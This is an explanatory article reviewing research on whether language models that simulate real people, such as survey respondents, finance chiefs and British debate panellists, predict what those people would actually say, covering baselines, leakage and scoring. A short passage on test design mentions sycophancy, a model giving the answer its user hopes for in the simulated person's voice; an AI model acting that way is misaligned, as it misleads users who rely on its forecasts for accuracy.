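# Can language models that simulate other people predict what those people would say?

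## Predicted positions, plausible replies and actual statements

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask such models to answer as somebody else. Debaters rehearse against simulated opponents, lawyers try out arguments on simulated judges, and the CIA has built simulated foreign leaders for its analysts to question. A simulated actor is a language model instructed to answer as a particular real person or office-holder. Its replies usually read well, but that does not show that they match what the real person would say. Researchers can check the match wherever that person's own answers, votes or decisions are on record.

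### How a simulated actor is made

Developers build the underlying model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this task involves imitating people, since a model needs some internal model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and the Assistant, the character most people meet when they open a chatbot, and reinforce replies that are helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains how a program that normally answers as a helpful assistant can also answer as a senator.

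To make a model answer as the senator, someone adds a role instruction, usually in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the conversation starts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles. The models did not always fully adopt the role. In roles close to the Assistant, such as researcher or lawyer, they typically still identified themselves as an AI while offering, for example, a lawyer's advice.

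A model given only a role instruction can draw only on what its training data contained about the person. Builders therefore supply a persona, meaning a description, a biography or a set of past statements. They can paste it into the prompt, have software search an archive for passages relevant to each question (retrieval), or train the model further on the person's writing (fine-tuning).

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications to an AI agent that uses Anthropic's model Claude, The Straits Times reported in *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He first used it to draft text, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him. Meta has a similar project at an early stage. The Irish Times reported in *Meta builds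 AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) that the company was training an animated version of Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. The recent thinking matters because his public statements leave out whatever he has decided since and told nobody outside the company.

Allaire, who is well placed to judge, was impressed by how well the bot captured the way he thinks and writes. But an employee who wants to know if he would approve a budget needs the bot to give the answer he would give, not just to resemble him.

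### Said, has held, would say

Suppose an employee chats with an AI version of her chief executive and concludes that the chief executive opposes a merger. She might tell a colleague that the chief executive said so, has held that view for a while, or would say so if asked. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

"She said p" is a claim about an event, so it needs a dated record of an actual statement, such as a transcript, recording, letter or vote. A simulated reply is not evidence that she said p, even if it repeats her words, because the reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model reproduced a passage or composed one. If the system also displays the passage it retrieved, that passage is the evidence.

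"She has held p" is a claim about a person's stance over a period of time. A single remark could be a joke, a slip or a courtesy to the audience, so the evidence for this claim must include several statements, or one statement and conduct consistent with it. The claim also needs dates, because people change their views. A good persona may contain all of this information, and a model may summarise it accurately.

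"She would say p if asked q" is a forecast, and p is the predicted position. No document can settle the forecast on the day someone makes it, but a track record of earlier forecasts, made in the same way and compared with what people went on to say, can support it. The forecast also depends on circumstances that may be missing from both the training data and the persona. The chief executive may have seen unpublished accounts or changed her mind yesterday. She may think the merger won't happen and still praise it in front of negotiators, or give one answer in March and another in June.

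Some research has directly studied changes of mind. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment that matched each human participant with a simulated agent, which received the participant's demographic and personality data and then read messages from peers. How well the agents reproduced the participants' shifts in belief depended on whether they were also given the participants' initial beliefs; demographics and personality were not enough. The participants were not chief executives, but the finding probably applies to executives too, because predicting how an argument will change someone's view requires knowing her current view. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) similarly criticizes the models of its day, whose simulated people often kept or merely rephrased a stance after a key assumption had changed, though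 newer models may do better.

A reply can sound exactly right without supporting any of the three claims. *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) distinguishes correspondence, a match with what real people do, from consistency, the coherence of the simulated character with its own profile. A character can fit its profile perfectly and still be wrong about what the person would do.

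*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulated reply can seem more plausible than the real one to people who don't know the person. A volunteer provided about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to build several simulations of that person on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Raters then ranked the real and simulated replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile, ranked one of the simulations significantly above the real person. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years most often ranked the real replies first. The study used one volunteer and an old, small model, so the gap between simulated and real replies may well have narrowed. Whatever the model, though, strangers are poorly placed to judge whether a reply is what the person would say, and most people who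 consult a simulated judge or foreign minister are strangers to the real one.

### The decision, the stance, the reasons and the wording

A forecast about a person can also be right in one respect and wrong in another. For example, a hypothetical legislator faces a bill to charge drivers to enter a city.

| Level | Predicted position | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | She votes no | The roll call |
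| General stance | She is against new charges on commuters | Her votes and statements on similar measures |
| Reasons | Her rural constituents have no train to take instead | Her speech or a later interview |
| Wording | She calls the toll "a tax on getting to work" | The transcript |

A simulation that correctly predicts a person's opinion, vote or wording may still get the others wrong. For example, it might predict that a politician dislikes tolls and will vote against one, when she privately likes them and votes no because her party told her to. A correctly predicted vote also doesn't reveal the reason for it, since two of her colleagues might both vote no, one because the toll is too high and the other because it is too low. A simulation could also produce her favourite phrase while getting her vote wrong.

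Language models seem to predict people's reasons poorly. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compares the reasons people gave for their reactions to product concepts with reasons a model generated for them. Predictions based on people's own reasons did best, and using the model's reasons instead often made them worse. For example, one respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect adequately, but a simulation can list the same ingredients as an advantage because the concept presents them that way.

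*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides fidelity to a person into six abilities: opinion, memory, reasoning, vocabulary, tone and syntax. The models of that year did best on vocabulary and opinion and poorly on memory. GPT-5's accuracy also depended on the form of the task. When it had to pick a person's real reply out of four candidates, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to write the reply itself, its accuracy on the ranking version of the test was 48.5%. The way a simulation is built matters too. In the messaging experiment by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning mostly helped with the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while retrieval mostly helped with opinions and preferences. So a simulation may sound like someone because of a technique that does little to capture her views.

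### What a fair test needs

If the legislator casts 100 votes, siding with her party on 90 and breaking with it on 10 (the numbers are again illustrative), a persona that always gives the party line scores 90%. It predicts none of the 10 defections, which are probably why anyone wanted a forecast of her in particular.

The party line is a useful baseline, a simple prediction made without simulating the person, which a simulation has to beat to show that it adds anything. But overall accuracy can hide a success as easily as a failure. Suppose another simulation predicts 14 defections, of which 6 turn out to be real. It gets 82 of the 90 loyal votes and 6 of the 10 defections right, or 88% overall. That is two points below the party line's 90%, yet the simulation finds more than half of the votes on which she departs from her party. A test that reports only overall accuracy will miss this advantage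 in individual fidelity, the degree to which a simulation captures how one person differs from others, as opposed to matching the average.

The same mistake is possible with groups. *Fair Like Us* (2026), an audit of models' judgements about fair division, gives the example of an offer that three of four people accept and a model accepts all four times. The model matches the most common human answer 100% of the time, but it matches the individual people 75% of the time. On the stricter, person-by-person measure, the models in the audit scored between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4). The baseline for that measure was to give the most common human answer to every question.

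Chance can be the wrong baseline even for a question with two possible answers. In *Reading or Remembering*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2 percent. Random guessing scores 0.5 on their measure. Models that could not have seen most of the outcomes still scored up to 0.64 by using general associations with dates and eras. A model simulating a central banker could likewise score above chance from similar associations alone.

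One of the better controls is to swap the person. Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Say It*, recorded 14 people's conversations by smartwatch for 7 to 10 days each and had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the intention behind a person's next remark, such as deflecting a question, without trying for the words. With behaviour patterns drawn from the person's own history, the predictions scored 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the current conversation alone they scored 0.463, and with another participant's patterns 0.460. Somebody else's history was worth nothing, so the gain came from information about this particular person. (Another model, GPT-5, graded the similarity of the descriptions. The 0.597 is therefore not a share of correct forecasts.)

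A test also needs a record that the model has not seen. Leakage occurs when the true outcome is already in the training data or the prompt, so the model recalls it while appearing to predict it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) defines leakage in terms of the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting and the later date on which its training data end. Anything written between those dates can reveal the outcome, even if it doesn't include the test question, such as a newspaper profile that describes the legislator as a rebel on tolls.

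Even a little leakage distorts the score. Zhang and Stadie model it as moving the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome, which multiplies the usual squared error by (1 − *w*)². Suppose a leak-free forecast gives the legislator a 20% chance of defecting, and she defects. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.4², or 0.16. On a vote where everyone expected her to be loyal, and she was, there was hardly any error to remove. Leakage therefore reduces the error most for outcomes that were surprising and widely covered, such as a famous politician's well-known defections, so "predicting" those is only weak evidence of a simulation's accuracy.

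Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out that models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge belong to which date. Search tools with a date limit also leak later information. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the results included an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, a subject relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

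Comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff also does little to settle whether it already knew the answers. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their training data ended. Four of the five scored better on the older questions, which the check would treat as a sign of leakage. They could not have memorised the answers, but their knowledge was more current for the months just after the cutoff. Even when leakage does occur, it doesn't always improve forecasts much. Arunkumar and colleagues found that six of seven open models released in 2024 recalled past growth better than a model without access to the outcomes, but any benefit to their forecasts of growth was too small for the data to detect. The simplest and cleanest test is still to record the forecast before the person speaks.

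Once the legislator has spoken, the score should depend on how well the forecast matches what she said, by a standard of success fixed beforehand, and not on how convincing the reply sounded. The question should not reveal the answer the user hopes for, because the model may give that answer in the legislator's voice. This would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, please or give way to its user at the expense of accuracy. Some questions should cover topics on which her record is thin, to test for over-completion, which is supplying a complete and definite answer where the available evidence supports only a partial one or none. The best response to those questions may be to abstain by saying "I don't know", and a scoring rule that counts every abstention as an error will reward guessing.

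## Survey respondents and finance chiefs whose real answers are known

Surveys are a good way to test simulated people, because many people answer the same questions and some of them answer twice. A researcher can compare each simulated answer with the real one, with the average answer, and with what the same person said on another day. Most respondents are also private individuals whose answers nobody has published under their names, which limits what a model can have memorised about them.

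### What "85% as accurate" means

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer first spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and their views on society, using a sociologists' script and follow-up questions. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's full transcript, told it to imitate that person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

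The simulations picked the person's actual answer 68.85% of the time, so almost a third of their answers were wrong. The participants repeated their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. The widely quoted "85% as accurate" is the first number divided by the second, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The division accounts for people's inconsistency. If someone picks "agree" in June and "disagree" in July, it would be unfair to blame the simulation for failing to predict the change.

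A simulation can score well on the ratio with very little information about a person. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The 2024 paper also didn't compare the simulations with the simpler method of giving everyone the most common answer.

The current version of the paper, from late 2026, includes that comparison. It has a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers also dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview script, leaving 150.

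| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

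Always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the 2024 ratio (59.3 divided by 79.5), so most of an "85%" can come from information about what Americans in general think. A more informative measure is how far a model gets from the most common answer's 59.3% toward the person's own consistency of 79.5%. A model given the interview covers half of that distance, and one given both the interview and the survey answers covers two thirds.

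This gain in predicting individuals comes from the information about the person. With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 did about one point better than guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues also compared the simulations of 200 participants with a generic simulation given no information about anyone. The demographic simulations agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

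Some of the gain comes from interviews that already contain or imply the answer. Even after the researchers removed overlapping questions, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The survey-based simulations had a different advantage, because they used the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, and someone's view of one institution is a fair guide to their view of another.

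What people said about themselves was much less useful for predicting what they did with money. The participants played five economic games with real payments, in which they chose, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, and predicting the average choice missed by 0.28. Two weeks later the participants missed their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was something left to predict. The interview and survey answers did not help. (Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.)

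### Splitting an answer into its parts

The most common answer is a useful baseline, but it does not show which part of a person's views a simulation has missed. To identify that part, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) divides a person's answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. Some of the deviation is noise, which would change if the person answered again. The rest is stable and consists of a general tendency, such as rating nearly everything highly, and a part specific to the question.

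Suppose Dana, an invented respondent, rates her support for three policies from 0 to 100:

| Policy | Average answer | Dana's answer | Deviation | General tendency | Question-specific part | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fuel tax | 40 | 74 | +34 | +6 | +24 | +4 |
| More housing | 60 | 55 | −5 | +6 | −8 | −3 |
| Public broadcasting | 50 | 41 | −9 | +6 | −16 | +1 |

If Dana answered many times, the noise would cancel out and her answers would settle at 70, 58 and 40. Across the three policies, these are on average 6 points higher than other people's answers, which is her general tendency. The question-specific part is what remains after subtracting those 6 points, and it contains what most people would call her opinions. She wants a much higher fuel tax than other people do and is less keen on public broadcasting.

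Someone who knows nothing about Dana and predicts the average answers will miss by 34, 5 and 9 points, or 16 on average. That scores 84 out of 100 on the accuracy scale common in this research. Adding her general tendency of 6 points would improve the fuel tax prediction and worsen the other two. A forecaster would need the question-specific part to know where she stands on each policy.

Ahn and colleagues needed people who had answered the same questions twice, because it is impossible to tell from a single answer how much of a deviation is noise. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues built for testing simulations of particular people, often called "digital twins". It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences, some of which they later answered again. Ahn and colleagues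 analysed 49 of the repeated questions, with a median of about four weeks between the two answers.

They found that 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. The question-specific part made up 54.8 of those 61.2 percentage points, and the general tendency only 6.4. The GPT-4.1-mini simulations recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer, which the model had not seen, recovered 58% of the question-specific part and would have recovered more without its own noise.

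So noise in people's answers cannot explain most of what the simulations missed. People had stable views on these questions, and the model mostly failed to predict them.

### Four datasets and the average answer

Repeated answers were available for only one dataset, but Ahn and colleagues could calculate deviations in four. They scored each model by the squared correlation between the deviations it predicts and the deviations people show. The score is 0% if the two are unrelated and 100% if they rise and fall in exact proportion. A model that always predicted a third of Dana's true deviation would still get 100%, so predicting deviations that are too small by a constant factor does not lower the score.

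| Dataset | Simulation | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the average answer | Squared correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy: new studies with Twin-2K-500 participants | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES: a 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210: social science experiments | Socrates, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

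The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but their definitions differ somewhat, so they are comparable only within a row. In every row the average answer does slightly better than the simulation. The Twin-2K-500 row is a direct counterpart to the "85%" figure. Dividing accuracy by the participants' own consistency gives 89% for the simulations, but 92.6% for the average answer.

The correlations are small, but the predictions do contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% when predictions were matched to the right participants.

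The model also did much better on people's own policy views than on other topics. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether participants supported a policy, the question-specific part that the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation in deviations. The figure was 1.5% on ten others that asked them to estimate public support for each policy, and 0.4% on the remaining 29, even though people's answers to those 29 were nearly as stable in this respect as their policy views. In the election survey, too, GPT-3 did best on ideology and party identification and could predict almost nothing about patriotism.

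This is mildly encouraging for simulating a politician, because political opinions are correlated, so a few of them reveal a good deal about the rest. It is less encouraging for simulating how the politician would judge an unfamiliar problem. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, was used to predict deviations using the same records that went into the personas. Its squared correlation was 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times that of the language models. However, the regression could also learn from other participants' answers to each question, which the language models were not given.

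Other attempts at improvement helped only a little. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 went from 0.1% with no persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's full survey record. Given the same record, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, reaching 2.2% and 2.8%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the models of late 2026 could do better.

Fine-tuning on people's answers made the individual predictions worse. The question-specific part that the models recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation in the Megastudy, and from 5.7% to 0.5% in Twin-2K-500. The simulated answers in the Megastudy became almost as varied as the real ones, but more of that variation did not match the differences between the real people.

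That seems to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, who fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. But their model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions that were in the test. The experiments in SocSci210 suggest that this overlap matters a great deal. One fine-tuned version of Socrates had a squared correlation of 7.6% on the 170 studies it had trained on and 0.7% on 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8% on the new ones without any such training. Fine-tuning may therefore be a good way to fill in missing survey answers but a poor way to predict answers to questions nobody has asked before.

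### Does the average answer really beat the model?

It did in these four datasets, but that result needs two qualifications. One is that Park and colleagues' simulations beat the most common answer by 10 to 13.5 points when they had an interview or both kinds of self-report. Park and colleagues used a newer model and richer information, and many of their questions concerned politics, religion and family, where one answer helps predict another. They also counted exact matches, whereas Ahn and colleagues mostly measured how far off each prediction was. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. But Opus 5.5 barely beat the most common answer when it had only demographics, which suggests that a better model is not enough without better information about the person.

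The other qualification is that the average answer can be calculated only after other people have answered the same question. Someone who wants to know how a particular senator would respond to a new proposal usually has no such average to use instead of a model's prediction. The comparison is still a good reason to doubt that a high accuracy score reflects knowledge of an individual.

Any user can compare a persona's answer with the answer the same model gives to the same question without a persona. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. For their Megastudy, they invited Twin-2K-500 participants to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 received each person's answers to the original 500 or so questions and then predicted their responses on 164 outcomes.

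| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None: random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None: the model without a persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full survey record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over no persona, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over demographics. The result is therefore disappointing even against baselines available to users. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed this study's predictions, so the two papers' Megastudy results do not come from independent experiments.

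The correlations improved more than the accuracy did. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while simulations based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every guess is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. A simulation can therefore be somewhat useful for judging which of two colleagues is more likely to object, even if it is no better at predicting what either will say.

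The correlation between simulated and real answers also depends on how researchers calculate it. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between interview-based simulations and real people on the "Big Five" personality traits, calculated across the five scores within each person. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a prediction that fits the typical person will do well on this measure. When they instead compared people with one another on each trait, the correlation was 0.56. Participants' own answers two weeks later correlated with their original answers at 0.95 by the first method and 0.86 by the second.

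### Why simulated people are too alike

Simulated answers usually vary less than real ones, as they did on 154 of the 164 outcomes in the Megastudy. Ahn and colleagues measured the spread of simulated answers as a fraction of the real spread. They found medians of 0.63 in the Megastudy, 0.58 in Twin-2K-500 and 0.49 in SocSci210, but the median was 0.99 in the election survey. In the study by Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5's answers had a spread of 0.70 when it was given demographics and 0.87 when it was given interviews and survey answers.

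This is plainly a defect if a thousand simulated people are meant to replace a poll, because unusual opinions disappear. But it is partly useful for predicting one person, since a forecaster who knows little about that person should guess close to the average and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

If predictions and answers have a correlation of *r*, squared error is smallest when the predictions have *r* times the spread of the answers. In the Megastudy, the correlation between predicted and actual deviations was about 0.21 (the square root of 4.44%), but the predictions typically had 0.63 times the spread of the answers. The simulated people varied less than real people, but still about three times as much as they should have to minimize squared error. This probably helps explain why the average answer was a more accurate prediction.

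A wider spread of answers is therefore not evidence of a better simulation. The fine-tuned model in the Megastudy reached 93% of the human spread but became worse at telling people apart. Spread is worth checking alongside a measure of whether the model gives the differing answers to the right people.

### Finance chiefs and their unpublished answers

The respondents so far are ordinary members of the public, but users mostly want to simulate people with expertise and a public role. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) comes closer to that case by simulating chief financial officers (CFOs) of American companies. CFOs answer a quarterly survey, now run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks, and one question asks them to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 answers from publicly traded companies between 2002 and 2025, the researchers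 had GPT-5.4 play the CFO who gave it.

The researchers gave the model the CFO's name and the company's name, industry, size and location. They also gave it the survey date and told it not to use any later information. The model could search the web. If the CFO had answered the survey before, the researchers included up to 12 of that person's past scores and the model's earlier forecasts of them. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the results.

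The model is very unlikely to have seen the answers themselves, because the survey has never published individual responses and Duke's agreement with OpenAI excludes the submitted data from training. This is a great advantage over public interest-rate decisions, which a model may have memorized. It also avoids a problem that Peng and colleagues noticed in the Megastudy. Their simulated people strongly preferred the default option in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had been trained on descriptions of the classic experiment.

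Knowledge of later economic events is harder to exclude. The model was trained on text about the financial crisis and the pandemic, and telling it to forget them may not work. Graham and colleagues checked the survey from the first quarter of 2020, with a cutoff of 14 February, and found no drop in simulated optimism before the pandemic hit. This is reassuring, but it covers only one quarter, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out indirect contamination.

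Two other results make this less of a worry. Gemma 4, an open model that ran without web search, did almost as well as GPT-5.4, so leaks through the search tool cannot explain much of GPT-5.4's performance. The simulated scores also distinguished more optimistic CFOs from less optimistic ones within the same quarter. Hindsight about the economy would not help with that, because it would tend to push all of the quarter's forecasts in the same direction.

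Overall, the simulated scores explained 27% of the variation in the real ones. How well they did depended overwhelmingly on whether the model had seen the person's past answers. The researchers showed this by repeating the forecasts for the same 3,594 answers with different parts of the prompt removed:

| Information in the prompt | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 9.5% |
| Profile of the executive and firm only | 9.5% |
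| Profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Past answers only | 30.8% |
| Past answers and profile | 35.7% |
| Past answers, profile and web search | 37.5% |

The first three rows may matter most to people who consult simulated public figures. With web search and no profile, the model had the date and could look up the state of the economy, but it had no information about whom it was simulating. Adding the executive's name, the company and a dozen details about them, while keeping web search, improved the fit by 0.1 percentage points. The fit of about 10% in these rows probably reflects the economic mood that all CFOs shared at the time.

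The spread of the scores fits this interpretation. Within a quarter, the scores of simulated first-time respondents had 0.26 times the spread of the real ones, so the model was giving them all nearly the same score. For respondents with past answers, the ratio was 0.90. The simulated scores accounted for 10% of the variation in the real scores for people with no past answers, 33% for those with one to three, and 49% for those with more.

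The model learns from past answers, in part, how a person uses the scale. One executive's 70 may reflect the same mood as another's 55, and the prompt included an instruction to use past scores as a guide to the person's usual level. Knowing how an executive uses the scale helps predict a number, but it reveals little about how the executive would argue or decide.

The model might also be repeating the CFO's previous answer. To test this, Graham and colleagues looked at 1,980 cases in which the CFO had also answered in the previous quarter, and included that earlier answer in the analysis. The simulated score still helped predict the new answer, even after they accounted for each firm's usual level and the general mood of each quarter. On a related question, about CFOs' optimism for their own companies, the previous answer added nothing once they included the simulated score. The simulations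 did less well on a third question, about expected revenue growth, where they explained only 7% of the variation.

These checks do not show how much GPT-5.4 improves on a simple calculation from a person's past answers. The prompt contained up to 12 of those answers and their average, so the model could outperform the last answer simply by staying near the average. Graham and colleagues do not report how much of the variation the average, or even the last answer, would explain by itself.

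The percentages also describe how well the simulated scores track the real ones after a statistical adjustment, which someone reading the raw scores has not made. When the model rated one CFO 10 points more optimistic than another, the real difference was only 5.7 points on average. The published means, spreads and fit imply that the raw scores had a typical error (root mean square) of about 17 points. Giving everyone the overall average for 2002 to 2025 would have produced an error of 17.6. Shrinking the simulated differences by the right amount would reduce the error to about 15, but finding that amount requires real answers.

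Graham and colleagues suggest running the simulations live alongside future surveys, which would remove the remaining doubt about hindsight. The live results could also be compared with each person's past average. The researchers expect the simulations to get worse if CFOs stop answering, because the model would have no new answers to learn from.

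## Debaters on British television

Researchers can easily check whether a simulation predicted a survey answer correctly, because the answer is a number or a ticked box. People preparing for a debate want to predict their opponent's argument, which is harder to score. The BBC programme *Question Time* offers many real examples of such arguments. Audience members ask a panel of politicians and other well-known people about the week's news, and each panellist answers.

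In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate panellists from 30 episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021 and answer the questions put to them. They excluded panellists without a Wikipedia page and made a few smaller cuts, which left 520 real answers from 112 people. About half of the panellists were politicians, and the rest were mostly business people, journalists, medical experts and writers.

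For each answer, the prompt described the panellist using only the first paragraph of their Wikipedia article, which typically covers career, offices and party. It included none of the person's past statements. The prompt also contained the question and an instruction to answer in about 200 words in a conversational tone.

In June 2024 the researchers showed the answers to a representative sample of 948 British adults, without telling them that a model had written some. One group saw single answers with the speaker's name. Another saw the real and simulated answers side by side, and a third saw single answers with the speaker's biography. At least two people judged each item. All three groups rated authenticity, which the researchers defined as the degree to which the speaker could have said this in a debate. The first two groups also rated coherence (the answer's logical flow) and relevance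 (how well it addressed the question).

### How big was the advantage?

The simulated answers scored higher than the real ones on all three measures. The published article reports effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations (*r*), while the researchers' 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, gives Cohen's *d* for the same ratings.

| Comparison | Rating | *r* (published) | *d* (preprint) |
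|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated over real, seen singly | Authenticity | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| | Relevance | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| | Coherence | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| Simulated over real, side by side | Authenticity | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| | Relevance | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | Coherence | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Simulated over real, singly with biographies | Authenticity | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Real answer: right speaker over wrong speaker | Authenticity | 0.39 | 0.46 |
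| Simulated answer over real answer with wrong speaker | Authenticity | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between average ratings divided by their standard deviation, so people who saw one answer at a time rated the simulated answers about two thirds of a standard deviation more authentic than the real ones. The rank-biserial correlation, *r*, is based on the differences between ratings, ranked by size. It is the share of the ranks favouring the simulated answers minus the share favouring the real ones. An *r* of 0.55 is a split of about 78% to 22% in favour of the simulated answers, and an *r* of 0.28 is 64% to 36%.

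The preprint and the published article agree on the main pattern. The simulated answers' advantage in authenticity shrank a lot when people could compare the answers directly, while their advantages in coherence and relevance remained large. For single answers, the preprint describes the authenticity effect as "medium" and the published article describes it as "large". The University of Passau's announcement of the study said that participants "overwhelmingly" rated the simulated answers as more authentic, coherent and relevant, which is fair for coherence and relevance but too strong for authenticity.

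The advantage was also smaller among raters who saw biographies, which is a little surprising, since the model had written its answers from those same biographies. The biographies may not be the cause, though. The researchers didn't ask this group about coherence or relevance, so a general liking for tidy answers may have affected its authenticity ratings less.

As a control, some participants saw a real answer with the name and biography of a randomly chosen other panellist. They rated it as less authentic than did participants who saw the same answer with the right name, so participants did not simply believe anything that looked like a debate answer. But this was an easy test, because a random swap could credit a cabinet minister's answer to an actor, or a Conservative's to a Labour MP, and a participant would need only a rough idea of both people to notice the mismatch. Crediting the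 answer to another politician from the same party would have better tested whether people recognise an individual.

If authenticity ratings measured accuracy, a simulation could at best tie with the real person. Something other than accuracy must therefore explain why simulated *Question Time* panellists were rated as more authentic than the real ones. The same thing happened in *Digital Avatars* (2024), where simulated versions of Donald Trump and Joe Biden answered 17 questions from a 2020 presidential debate, and judges rated both as more authentic than the real men.

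### Different answers that sounded right

The participants who saw both answers side by side also judged whether the answers had the same content. They rated about half of the pairs (255 of 520) as different and about a third as similar. Herbold and colleagues then examined how the answers differed in a random sample of 50 of the pairs rated as different.

| What the two answers did | Pairs |
|---|---|
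| Both addressed the question and took the same stance | 16 |
| Both addressed the question and took different stances | 13 |
| Both addressed a question that did not require a stance | 5 |
| Only the simulated answer addressed the question | 14 |
| Only the real answer addressed the question | 2 |

In 21 of the 50 pairs, the answers differed only in their arguments or presentation. In another 13 pairs, the model put the panellist on a different side. The researchers estimate from this that about 13% of all the simulated answers took a different stance from the real one. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 19%. The estimate also assumes that no pair outside the "different" group had conflicting stances.

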